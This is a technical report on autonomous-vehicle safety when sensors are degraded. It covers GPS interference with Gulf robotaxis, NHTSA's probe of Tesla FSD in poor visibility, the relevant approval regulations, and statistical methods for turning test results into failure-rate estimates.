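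No comparable count exists for road vehicles, but drivers noticed the problem. In Dawn's *Ships on land and cars in the sea* (2026), a delivery driver in Dubai says a 10-to-15-minute trip took 30 minutes because the GPS kept freezing and changing the route. Some phones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) showed their owners at sea or in cities hundreds of kilometres away. Experts quoted in the article consider ships especially vulnerable because, unlike modern phones, they rely on a single, older GPS band. The shipping figures may therefore overstate how often a robotaxi's receiver failed.

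### How the robotaxi companies responded

In the first days of the war, three Chinese companies told Reuters how they were responding. The table also includes Autogo, which opened its service two weeks after the war began.

| Company | Where | Response |
|---|---|---|
| WeRide | Dubai | Suspended its robotaxis |
| WeRide | Abu Dhabi and Riyadh | Continued normal service |
| Apollo Go (Baidu) | The Gulf region | Monitored the situation and said it would adjust services as needed |
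| Pony.ai | Doha | Suspended road tests, then resumed them on 2 March |
| Pony.ai | Dubai | Suspended road tests, with no date for resuming |
| Autogo | Abu Dhabi | Began commercial service on 13 March |

Reuters connected WeRide's suspension to the conflict and did not mention GPS. WeRide had told its staff in the region to work from home and avoid unnecessary outings, and missile and drone attacks would be reason enough to take cars off the road. The company kept driving in Abu Dhabi, also in the UAE, which suggests that GPS interference was not the main reason, although the interference may have differed between the two cities. Neither the suspension nor the continued service therefore shows whether the cars could cope without GPS.

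WeRide returned to Dubai within weeks. Its pilot service there had begun in December 2025 with a specialist driver in each car, according to Dubai Media Office's *RTA launches pilot autonomous robotaxi service*. In February, the city issued a permit for driverless trials. On 31 March, WeRide (2026) announced a paid service in the coastal districts of Jumeirah and Umm Suqeim, with nobody from the company on board. WeRide described the period as "challenging times", but it is unclear how much GPS interference the cars encountered.

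### Autogo's claim to discard false signals

Autogo, a ride service that opened on Yas Island and belongs to the Abu Dhabi technology company K2, has described how its cars handle GPS interference. K2 director Omar Hanif Al Qassim told The National, a UAE newspaper, that the cars continually compare GPS with lidar, cameras and other sensors. If they detect an anomaly, he said, the software "automatically discards the false signal" and continues with the remaining sensors. He also said that safety "hasn't been a question at all".

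The claim is plausible for the kind of interference that Gulf residents described. The outlier test at the start of this section rejects readings that differ from the prediction by little more than a metre, so it would easily catch a jump of a hundred kilometres. Apollo's filter also resisted random false positions of up to 10 metres. The Autoware tests showed that a car does not need GPS to keep its lane if it can match its lidar scans to a map.

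Startup and a long series of rejected readings are harder to handle. Software such as Autoware uses GPS to find the car's first position, so where interference lasts for hours, an operator would have to enter the position by hand or start each car from a known place. If engineers have set the filter to restart from GPS after a certain number of rejected readings, the car may accept the false position. Al Qassim's description does not cover either case.

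The evidence for the claim comes almost entirely from the company. A reporter from The National took one ride, during which the safety officer never touched the steering wheel, but the reporter did not say whether there was any interference on the route at the time. K2 said that it had tested the cars over tens of thousands of kilometres and that staff in a control centre could override the cars' decisions. It gave no figures for position errors or for how often the safety officer or the control centre intervened.

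Even a perfect record in the Gulf would not show that a robotaxi can withstand a targeted attack like FusionRipper. Military interference covers a wide area, and nobody chooses the false positions to fit a particular car's route or filter. The Gulf experience is closer to a test with long outages and large jumps in position. Passing such a test would be valuable, because road vehicles are far more likely to meet this kind of interference than a targeted attack.

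### What happened later in 2026

Driverless services in Dubai kept growing. Apollo Go began carrying passengers there with Uber in August (Cabral, 2026, *Uber and Baidu start driverless taxi service in Dubai*). In September the city presented a new test centre for autonomous vehicles (The National, 2026, *Dubai unveils advanced testing ground to prepare autonomous vehicles for the roads*), which would be a natural place to test cars without GPS. *Uber commits $50m to expand autonomous vehicle services across Dubai by 2027* (The National, 2026) reports that the investment will bring driverless rides to more of the city, including its financial district. Interference remained a concern, and in December Combs (2026, *No direction home*) wrote that navigation problems had "skyrocketed in recent years".

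This growth suggests that the authorities and companies were satisfied with the cars, but it doesn't measure their safety. News searches up to early December 2026 found no report of a robotaxi crash or breakdown linked to GPS interference in the Gulf. But minor incidents might never reach the news, especially if a safety officer took over in time or a remote operator moved a stranded car.

Robotaxi operators probably hold better evidence. Those in Dubai must store data on vehicle movements, faults and accidents locally, according to *روبوتاكسي دبي*, a January article in Arabic from Khaleej Times. Similar records from WeRide's fleet in Abu Dhabi would be especially useful because its cars drove both before and during the interference. A fair comparison would use the same routes and account for changes in traffic during the war.

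A large effect would be detectable after relatively little driving. Suppose a fleet normally needs one intervention per 1,000 kilometres and drives 20,000 kilometres under interference. If the interference had no effect, the expected number of interventions would be about 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. A count of 40 would be very unlikely to occur by chance, but a count of 22 would be too close to 20 to distinguish any effect from chance.

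## The US investigation of Tesla's driving software in poor visibility

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is examining nine crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD uses only cameras to detect the road and other traffic. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. The investigation offers more independent evidence on degraded cameras than is available on robotaxis under GPS interference in the Gulf, where most information comes from the operators.

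Glare and fog degrade any camera's view. NHTSA is investigating whether FSD detects this degradation and warns the driver early enough to respond.

### From four crashes to an engineering analysis

A 2021 order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance software. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 in response to four of these reports. By March 2026 the count had reached nine, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), and the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Chakraborty (2026), in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, cites a Reuters report that the agency must complete this step before it can seek a recall.

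| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla starts to drop radar and adds software that detects a degraded camera view |
| 28 November 2023 | A Tesla using FSD kills a pedestrian in Arizona |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins work on an update to the detection software |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens the preliminary evaluation, covering about 2.4 million vehicles |
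| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA opens the engineering analysis, covering about 3.2 million vehicles |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 questions, due on 12 August |
| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA gives Tesla until 23 September for eight of the answers |

The nine crashes caused one reported death and one reported injury. NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

The 3.2 million vehicles are Tesla cars and Cybertrucks from model years 2016 to 2026 equipped with FSD. Far fewer are regularly driven with it. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said FSD had 1.7 million paying customers. Some of those customers live outside the United States.

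NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) lists the eight delayed answers, which include the data on each crash, the effect of software updates and the work on false alarms. Searches up to early December 2026 found no published reply from Tesla, no recall and no document closing the investigation. Tesla may well have replied without the reply being made public, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential.

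### The fatal crash in Arizona

The pedestrian died in Rimrock, Arizona, after a 2021 Model Y struck them, according to Green Car Reports' *The NHTSA is looking at the safety of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system*. Tesla reported the crash 212 days later and began work on the update the next day. The timing suggests a connection, though NHTSA does not claim one, and its summaries do not give the date Tesla learned of the crash. In a separate audit of late crash reports, NHTSA (2025) noted that Tesla blamed the delays on a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed.

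NHTSA's summaries omit the car's speed, the moment its view deteriorated and the time of any alert, so readers can't reconstruct the last seconds before the impact from them. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the letter with the 24 questions, the agency asked for more detail on every crash, including the speed at impact, the number and type of visibility alerts, the time between the last alert and the crash, the software version and any video.

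A crash counts under the letter if FSD was engaged at any point in the 15 seconds before it began, so Tesla cannot leave out a crash on the grounds that the software handed control back just before impact. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 375 metres in those 15 seconds.

### Detecting a degraded camera view

NHTSA's questions suggest that a trained classifier decides whether the view is good enough. The agency asks for the confidence value that triggers an alert, the number of training images with fog, glare or dust, and the counts of correct and incorrect detections. As with the positioning monitor in VAIPOSA, the alarm threshold has to balance missed detections against false alarms, which here can mean braking for no reason on a clear road. NHTSA also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce such events, and whether those changes made the software miss more real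 cases of poor visibility.

Fog can make an occupied road look empty, so when the software detects no car ahead, one may still be there. In additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's replies, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. To avoid this, the software has to estimate how far away it could detect a car if one were there.

NHTSA has asked for that distance in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with the fog density or visibility range where Tesla knows it. The answers could form a severity sweep in physical units, which the synthetic image corruptions described earlier mostly lack. In its letter, NHTSA also asks which conditions the software cannot recognise at all. Its definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the car can overcome itself, such as ordinary rain with its wipers or darkness with its headlights.

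Radar can measure the distance to a car through fog that hides it from a camera, so adding it would provide an independent check. During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which Electrek (2026) highlighted in its coverage of the letter. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has requested the tests and internal messages behind it. NHTSA does not describe the document's contents, and the title alone is not evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

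### Time for the driver to respond

The letter asks how long the software takes to recognise a poor-visibility condition after it comes into view, how soon an alert follows, and how much time passes between the alert and disengagement, when FSD hands control to the driver. It also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers at or before disengagement.

If the driver does nothing until the alert, the distance the car needs is

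d = v (t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t₁ the time to recognise the condition, t₂ the delay before the alert, t₃ the driver's reaction time and a the braking deceleration. Suppose a car travels at 25 metres per second, the software takes three seconds to recognise glare and alerts the driver at once, and the driver takes two seconds to brake at 6 metres per second squared. The car covers 125 metres before the brakes act and another 52 while stopping. It will hit a stationary vehicle that was less than 177 metres away when the glare began.

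In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until just before impact. With one second's warning, the driver in this example would still be reacting when the car hit the obstacle.

Even an instant alert may not be enough in thick fog. If visibility is 50 metres, an attentive driver cannot see a stopped car until it is 50 metres away, but needs 102 metres to react and stop from 25 metres per second. Stopping within 50 metres requires a speed of about 15 metres per second or less. Software that issues a warning but does not slow the car therefore leaves the driver to notice the danger and slow down before any obstacle appears.

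In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver looking at the road could easily miss a silent message on the screen. Tesla may have wanted to spare drivers unnecessary warnings, which they can learn to ignore. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the changes and for any study of their effect on safety.

### Tesla's updates and the evidence for them

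Tesla told NHTSA that its update to the detection software "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. By Tesla's own analysis, the update would have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had received it. The agency's concerns cover both the original detection software and the updated version.

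Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. If the technique uses the sensor's raw readings, it could plausibly recover detail that ordinary image processing loses in a bright scene. It could do much less about fog and dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla to provide a technical description, the test results and a list of the hardware that can use the technique, and to say whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

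Version 15 of FSD began reaching drivers in November 2026. Tesla claims that it cuts critical driver interventions by a factor of 25, but Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* points out that the company does not share the baseline. The claim also does not separate good visibility from bad. Intervention counts miss the failure that NHTSA is investigating, because a driver who does not realise that the cameras' view is degraded has no reason to intervene.

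According to *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, Tesla's V15 software adapts better to bad weather but monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the faster driving profiles. The better adaptation could help in fog, but the weaker monitoring could make drivers slower to take over. Tesla does not appear to have published figures for either effect.

### Supervised and driverless cars

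An FSD driver is responsible for watching the road at all times, whether or not an alert appears. But people become less vigilant when software handles routine driving well, an effect called automation complacency. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a possible extreme case from October 2026. A driver whose Tesla hit a parked patrol car reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. A sleeping driver would not notice a silent yellow message. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and nobody had established that poor visibility played a part.

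NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the software's abilities, or that they were responsible for intervening. In its letter, the agency therefore asks Tesla to assess 15 public statements and videos about FSD. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believed this would have little reason to take over when fog appeared.

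Reliable detection of a degraded view is even more important in a driverless car than in a supervised one, because there is no driver to warn. The software has to detect the problem, slow down and make a fallback stop without help, and it has to act while the camera view is still clear enough to find a safe place to stop.

The engineering analysis covers only the supervised versions of FSD. Tesla also operates about 1,000 driverless taxis, by NHTSA's estimate, and a petition about their speed near schools is a separate matter, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition* (2026). The crash record of supervised FSD could not be applied to those taxis, even if both used the same detection software, because supervising drivers prevent some crashes by taking over.

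In April 2026 Musk acknowledged that cars with Tesla's Hardware 3 computer would never run the unsupervised version, so drivers of many older cars will still have to take over when the software fails.

### Crash reports without mileage

Nine crashes are enough to raise serious doubts about whether FSD always detects poor visibility and gives drivers a timely warning. With video and vehicle logs, investigators can also work out what went wrong in each one. The reports cannot show how often this happens, or whether FSD is more dangerous than a human driver in the same fog. For that, one needs a rate:

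crash rate = crashes in poor visibility / miles driven in poor visibility

Suppose FSD had driven a billion miles during that period. If 1 per cent of those miles were in poor visibility, nine crashes would mean a rate of 0.9 per million miles driven in such conditions. If the share were 0.1 per cent, the rate would be 9 per million. A fair comparison with human drivers would also need their crashes and mileage in similar conditions.

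NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by vehicle model and driving mode, which would separate FSD from manual driving, but not for mileage by visibility. The requested figures start in July 2024, seven months after the fatal crash. A crash rate calculated from all nine crashes and this mileage would therefore combine crashes and miles from different periods and visibility conditions.

The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. None of the nine crashes came from a complaint to the agency. In a separate case about FSD breaking traffic laws, NHTSA counted 58 incidents, of which 44 came from complaints and only 14 were crashes. A driver can easily see that the car ran a red light, but may never learn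 that glare hid a vehicle from its cameras if no crash followed. The visibility case therefore includes no near misses, although these may be much more common than crashes.

These gaps also make it hard to tell whether an update reduces crashes. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the expected and actual reduction in crash rate from each relevant change. Suppose there were six poor-visibility crashes in the year before an update and three in the year after, with the same mileage in fog and glare. If the update had no effect, chance alone would split nine crashes at least this unevenly about half the time. If the second year instead had fewer foggy days, even a much larger drop in crashes could be misleading.

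Tesla could estimate the missing mileage from other data. A car's position, heading and the time of day show when it was driving towards a low sun. Weather stations record fog and dust, though less reliably for a particular stretch of road. Researchers could check a sample of these trips against camera footage. FSD's visibility alerts would be a poor basis for the count because they would omit the miles on which the software failed to detect its degraded view.

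## What approval rules require and how test results become a risk estimate

NHTSA began examining Tesla's software only after crashes, but an approval authority has to decide whether to approve a car before it goes on sale, using the manufacturer's documents and a limited number of tests. Four texts guide that decision in much of the world: UN Regulation No. 157, a newer UN regulation on automated driving systems, EU Regulation 2022/1426 and the standard ISO 21448. All four include general duties that cover degraded sensors, but they contain much less about driving without satellite positioning.

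### Automated lane keeping on motorways

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in their lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a driver who must be available to take over. It has been in force since January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties.

The system must continuously check itself for failures. If it detects one that affects its ability to meet the rules, it must immediately prompt the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it makes a fallback stop, known as a minimum risk manoeuvre. This normally starts at least ten seconds after the prompt, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may start at once. The system must also compensate for conditions that reduce its detection range, for example by slowing down.

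These duties don't clearly cover the loss of satellite signal in a tunnel. The regulation gives a single sensor failure and the loss of data needed to calculate the car's path as two examples of a failure. A satellite receiver still works in a tunnel, so the outage counts only if the system needs the missing position. A car could drive on without that position if it follows lane lines by camera, but not if it steers by satellite position.

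The regulation is more specific about detecting other traffic. A system limited to 60 km/h must detect road users at least 46 metres ahead, and one that drives at 130 km/h needs 150 metres. The authority checks these distances on a track, and also tests the car with stationary vehicles, pedestrians and cars that cut in. None of the prescribed track or road tests removes the car's satellite-derived position or shifts it by a fixed amount.

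The authority must also simulate a fault in at least one unit, but it must not test several unit failures at once. This excludes fault combinations like those missing from the Autoware tests. The authority can still drive through a real tunnel, where GPS and lidar matching can both be weak even if no unit has failed.

Tunnels are only "recommended" in the list of public-road scenarios, and the authority may accept documents instead if the test drive does not include one. The entry refers to the rule on planned events, which therefore treats a tunnel mainly as a place where automated driving may have to end. Under that rule, the system must ask the driver to take over early enough that the car could still stop before the event. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres during a ten-second wait and another 163 while braking at 4 metres per second squared, so the request has to come at least 524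 metres before the tunnel.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers deliberate interference by referring to UN Regulation No. 155 on cybersecurity. No. 155 lists false GNSS messages as a threat but sets no limit on how far they may move a car. Newer versions of No. 157 may differ in detail, because a Council of the EU document lists further amendments for a UN session in June 2026.

### Driverless vehicles in the EU and UN rules

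*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to vehicles that drive themselves in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. Such a vehicle must recognise the limits of its operating domain, anticipate leaving it and make a fallback stop at the boundary. It must also diagnose its faults and stop if a failure prevents it from driving. The target deceleration is again at most 4 metres per second squared, and the vehicle must stop in the "safest possible place".

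The vehicle must recognise conditions that include rain, snow, fog, light, lane markings, road type and, where relevant, geographical area. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include satellite reception. The performance requirements mention GPS only for recording where events such as collisions happened. If a vehicle crashes in a tunnel or while receiving false signals, that record could be missing or wrong.

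The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data and the performance of careful human drivers. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Automated driving must not carry more risk than comparable manual driving in the same operating domain.

The European Commission amended these rules in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment adds provisions for automated valet parking and removes the limit on how many such vehicles manufacturers can have approved. The parking provisions matter for positioning because covered car parks usually have no GPS. The 2022 regulation already lets a parking system use localisation markers, similar to the reflective sign in the South Korean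 tunnel test.

UN members adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, numbered 185 in the final draft, centers on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. In session records collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

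A parallel Global Technical Regulation extends the approach to countries with other certification systems, such as the United States. According to *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, the March draft sets general duties such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". It sets no quantitative performance requirements and does not require any particular technology. An amendment from June, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to describe how the system responds to failures and to document the limits of their simulation tools.

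The UN drafts contained some GNSS specifications. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists an October 2025 proposal from two industry associations to amend them. It is unclear from the proposal's title whether the specifications concern driving, data recording or something else.

A good argument against a fixed GPS test is that it would reveal little about a vehicle like the Autoware van, which probably did not use GPS while moving. Without one, however, two manufacturers can submit quite different evidence about the same tunnel, and the authority has to judge whether each submission is enough. A guidance document is meant to help with this, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes it as a draft that still needed restructuring before a meeting in September.

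### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

The car-safety standard ISO 26262 covers components that malfunction, such as a broken antenna. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as built but the design cannot handle the situation, such as when a tunnel blocks the signal to a working antenna. The EU regulation makes the same distinction between functional safety and operational safety. Regulation No. 157 requires its assessors to be competent in both standards, although it cites an earlier edition of ISO 21448.

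In the process the standard describes, engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that can expose a weakness in the design, and assess the possible consequences. They then improve the design or restrict its use, and test it against targets they set themselves. They must also search for hazardous situations that nobody has thought of yet. A manufacturer that follows this process properly should identify tunnels and satellite outages as triggering conditions, but the standard does not specify how many tunnel runs to make or how much error to allow.

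| Text | General duty | Specified numbers | Satellite loss or tunnels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN No. 157 | Detect failures, alert the driver, stop if there is no response | Detection range of 46 to 150 m | Tunnel as a recommended road scenario |
| EU 2022/1426 | Recognise operating limits and faults, stop safely | Target deceleration of at most 4 m/s² when stopping | GPS in the performance requirements only for event records |
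| New UN rules | Show by a safety case that there is no unreasonable risk | None for driving performance in the March technical draft | GNSS specifications in the drafts, purpose unclear |
| ISO 21448 | Find and reduce hazards that need no fault | The manufacturer sets its own targets | Depends on the manufacturer's analysis |

### From test results to a failure rate

Safety cases and self-set targets both require an estimate of how often the vehicle will fail. For sensor degradation, the expected failure rate is

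λ = Σ rᵢ pᵢ

where rᵢ is how often degradation of kind i occurs per hour of driving, and pᵢ is the chance that the vehicle fails when it does. The table applies this to invented figures for one fleet.

| Degradation | Times per 1,000 hours | Chance of failure each time | Failures per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel outage | 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.020 |
| GPS offset among tall buildings | 50 | 1 in 500 | 0.100 |
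| Dirt on the main camera | 5 | 1 in 100 | 0.050 |
| False satellite signals | 0.01 | 1 in 2 | 0.005 |
| Total | | | 0.175 |

False signals are by far the most dangerous event in this table, but they contribute least to the total because they are so rare. If the same fleet moved to a region with heavy interference and encountered false signals once every 100 hours, they alone would cause 5 failures per 1,000 hours. The total would be about 30 times as high, even though the vehicles had not changed.

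Fault frequencies have to come from road data, such as fleet records, maps and receiver logs, because testers choose how often faults occur in a test. The chance that a fault causes a failure is better measured in tests. In this fleet, tunnel outages cause one failure in 50,000 hours of driving, so waiting for enough failures on public roads would be slow and dangerous.

The event frequency from road data and the failure rate from tests must describe the same event. If the road data count every outage longer than a second but the tests use one-minute outages, multiplying the two figures doesn't give a valid risk estimate. Events that tend to coincide, such as GPS loss and weak lidar matching in a tunnel, need a separate row for the combination.

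Severity also matters within each row. The lane-keeping example gave the chance of the vehicle being over a lane line at four levels of GPS noise. The next table combines those results with two invented routes.

| GPS noise | Chance of being over a line | Share of time, city route | Share of time, highway route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m (as designed) | 0.02% | 90% | 99% |
| 1.0 m | 2.1% | 7% | 0.7% |
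| 1.5 m | 10.6% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2.0 m | 21.6% | 1% | 0.1% |

Multiplying and adding gives an estimate that the vehicle is over a line for 0.59 per cent of driving time on the city route and less than 0.08 per cent on the highway. About 97 per cent of the city figure comes from the tenth of the time when the noise exceeds its design level. Treating all four severity levels as equally likely would give 8.6 per cent, which is far too high for either route.

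### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose a car drives through a tunnel 300 times without failing. If its true chance of failure per run is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent. For n runs without a failure,

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1 per cent. A fleet that makes 10,000 tunnel passes a day could therefore have up to 100 failures a day without contradicting the test. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 runs cannot show that. If one of them had ended in a failure, the bound would be 1.6 per cent.

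The same calculation works for hours. Regulation No. 157 lets an authority end its public-road test after 16 hours if the car has encountered all the mandatory scenarios. Sixteen hours without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above 3/16 per hour, or roughly one failure every five hours. The drive is a check on the manufacturer's evidence, but it is far too short to establish a failure rate.

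The EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour equals 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per tunnel pass if a pass takes a minute. If one failure in a hundred is fatal, as Reid and colleagues assumed for localisation, the allowable failure rate is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per pass. Demonstrating that rate would take about 18 million passes without a failure, or almost five years for the fleet making 10,000 passes a day. The EU figure is an average over all driving, so a manufacturer might argue that tunnels can use more than their share of the risk, but a tenfold allowance would still require 1.8 million passes.

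Independence is often the weakest assumption. If the 300 runs took place in ten tunnels, 30 in each, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the tunnel, they provide little more evidence than ten independent tests. The upper bound is then 26 per cent. Repeating a run in the same tunnel with the same car and software mostly measures the effect of random noise, so runs in new tunnels are more informative. A software update can also make earlier runs irrelevant, unless the manufacturer can show that it did not affect the behaviour under test.

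### Importance sampling

Simulation makes millions of runs affordable, but most of them end without a failure and add little. Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so:

1. Describe how likely each sensor error x is on the road, with a probability density p(x).
2. Choose an artificial density q(x) that produces harmful errors more often.
3. Draw the errors from q and run the simulations.
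4. Give each failed run the weight p(x)/q(x) and each successful run 0, then average over all runs.

At the design noise level, the position error in the lane-keeping example has a standard deviation of 0.213 metres. The chance that this error puts the car over the right-hand line is 0.0084 per cent, or one draw in about 12,000. If the tester draws errors from a distribution of the same width centred on 0.8 metres, half of them cross the line. Each failure then gets a small weight, which is 0.0008 for an error of exactly 0.8 metres and less for larger errors. A thousand weighted draws give an estimate of the failure rate with a standard error of 6.5 per cent of that rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.8 million draws to be as precise.

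In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2017) applied the method to cars that cut in front of an automated vehicle. They modelled human lane changes from driving recorded in Michigan and made dangerous ones more frequent in the simulator. They estimated that each simulated mile exposed the vehicle to as many difficult situations as 2,000 to 20,000 ordinary miles.

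A poor choice of q can give a reassuring but wrong answer. If the tester forgot the left-hand line and centred the errors on the right-hand one, they would almost never put the car over the left-hand line. The estimate would then be half the true value, but its standard error would still be small.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to fail:

1. Let the simulator accept a chosen disturbance, such as a GPS error, at every time step.
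2. Have a search program, often one trained by reinforcement learning, choose the disturbances.
3. Reward it for causing a failure and for choosing likely disturbances, usually by adding up log p(x) over the run. Penalise runs that end safely.
4. Repeat until the search stops finding more likely failures, and give the best ones to the engineers.

In the lane-keeping example, where independent GPS errors are the only disturbance, algebra gives the answer that such a search should find. The most likely failure is a series of errors on the same side that grow by about a fifth each second. The last five are 0.66, 0.80, 0.98, 1.19 and 1.46 metres. None is more than three times the GPS noise, and they are dangerous because of the order in which they occur.

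Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Their search controlled both the pedestrians' movements and the noise in the car's sensors. A version based on deep reinforcement learning found collisions that were more probable than those found by a tree search, and it used fewer simulation steps. These collisions show engineers what to fix but do not give a failure rate. Engineers can estimate that rate with importance sampling, using the collisions to choose the sampling distribution q.

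### How far both methods depend on the noise model

Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing both use p(x), the assumed probability of each sensor error. In the lane-keeping example, doubling the GPS noise from half a metre to one metre made line crossings more than a hundred times as likely, so a model that assumes half a metre when the real noise is one metre would underestimate the risk by the same factor. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

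The timing of errors matters as much as their size. Under independent noise, five growing errors in a row on the same side are extremely unlikely, so an engineer might dismiss them. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, as multipath might produce, the same five errors are about 19,000 times as likely. Neither method can be used to detect this correlation, because both take the probabilities as given. Engineers therefore need recordings from real streets and tunnels for the noise model as well as for the frequencies in the risk sum.

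### Choosing between four responses

If the estimated risk is too high, the operator can ask for a policy that tolerates more noise, add a sensor, restrict the operating domain or rely on fallback stops.

A filter tuned to tolerate more noise is less accurate in ordinary driving, so its value depends on the route. Retuning the filter for 1.5 metres of GPS noise would raise the share of time spent over a line from less than 0.08 to 0.45 per cent on the highway route above, and from 0.59 to 0.62 per cent on the city route. Retuning helps only where high noise is common. For example, if the four noise levels took up 80, 10, 6 and 4 per cent of the time, it would cut the share from 1.7 to 1.0 per cent. An operator who knows only the failure curve cannot tell which of these cases applies.

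Adding another sensor can reduce the risk much further, provided that the same event does not disable both. For example, a second satellite receiver does not help in a tunnel. As the lane-keeping example showed, a lane camera helps a great deal unless worn markings or glare affect it. The added sensor also has its own faults, which need separate rows in the risk sum.

Restricting the operating domain reduces the frequency of a hazard. If the cars never enter tunnels, tunnel outages add nothing to the sum, and for a small fleet on a few routes this may well be the best choice. But detours have risks too. Suppose a tunnel pass has one chance in a million of failure, and avoiding it adds ten minutes of city driving at 20 failures per million hours. The detour then causes about 3.3 failures per million trips, compared with one for the tunnel.

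The car must also be able to locate the boundary. If it relies on GPS and a map, a position estimate 50 metres behind the true position could let it stop 50 metres inside the tunnel it was meant to avoid. Jamming is harder to handle because it can begin anywhere and isn't marked on any map, so the operator has to monitor signal quality and plan for a fallback stop.

### The risk of stopping inside a tunnel

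A fallback stop ends the risk of driving with degraded sensors but creates a risk of being hit while stationary. This is usually worthwhile on a quiet street with room to pull over. In a tunnel, there may be no hard shoulder, and the walls limit how far approaching drivers can see on a bend. A driver on a path with a 500-metre radius, 2.5 metres from the inner wall, can see about √(8 × 500 × 2.5), or 100 metres, ahead. As in the fog example, an attentive driver at 25 metres per second needs 102 metres to react and stop, so could hit the stationary car.

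Whether to stop therefore depends on how reliable the alarm is. Suppose that after a genuine alarm, driving on leads to a crash in 1 per cent of cases, and stopping in the tunnel leads to a crash in 0.2 per cent. Stopping is then five times safer. But if only one alarm in ten is genuine, driving on causes a crash after 0.1 per cent of all alarms, and stopping every time doubles that to 0.2 per cent. The monitors described earlier produced frequent false alarms, so this is a realistic concern.

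The response should also depend on what has failed. A car that has lost GPS but still sees the lane lines and the traffic ahead can probably drive slowly to the exit or to a lay-by, but one that has lost its only means of detecting obstacles has to brake at once. The rules allow for this distinction. Regulation No. 157 requires a stopping place that minimises risk under the circumstances, and it permits use of the system above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes to reach such a place. The EU's "safest possible place" could plausibly be beyond the tunnel exit, but the manufacturer would have to show that the car can get there safely.

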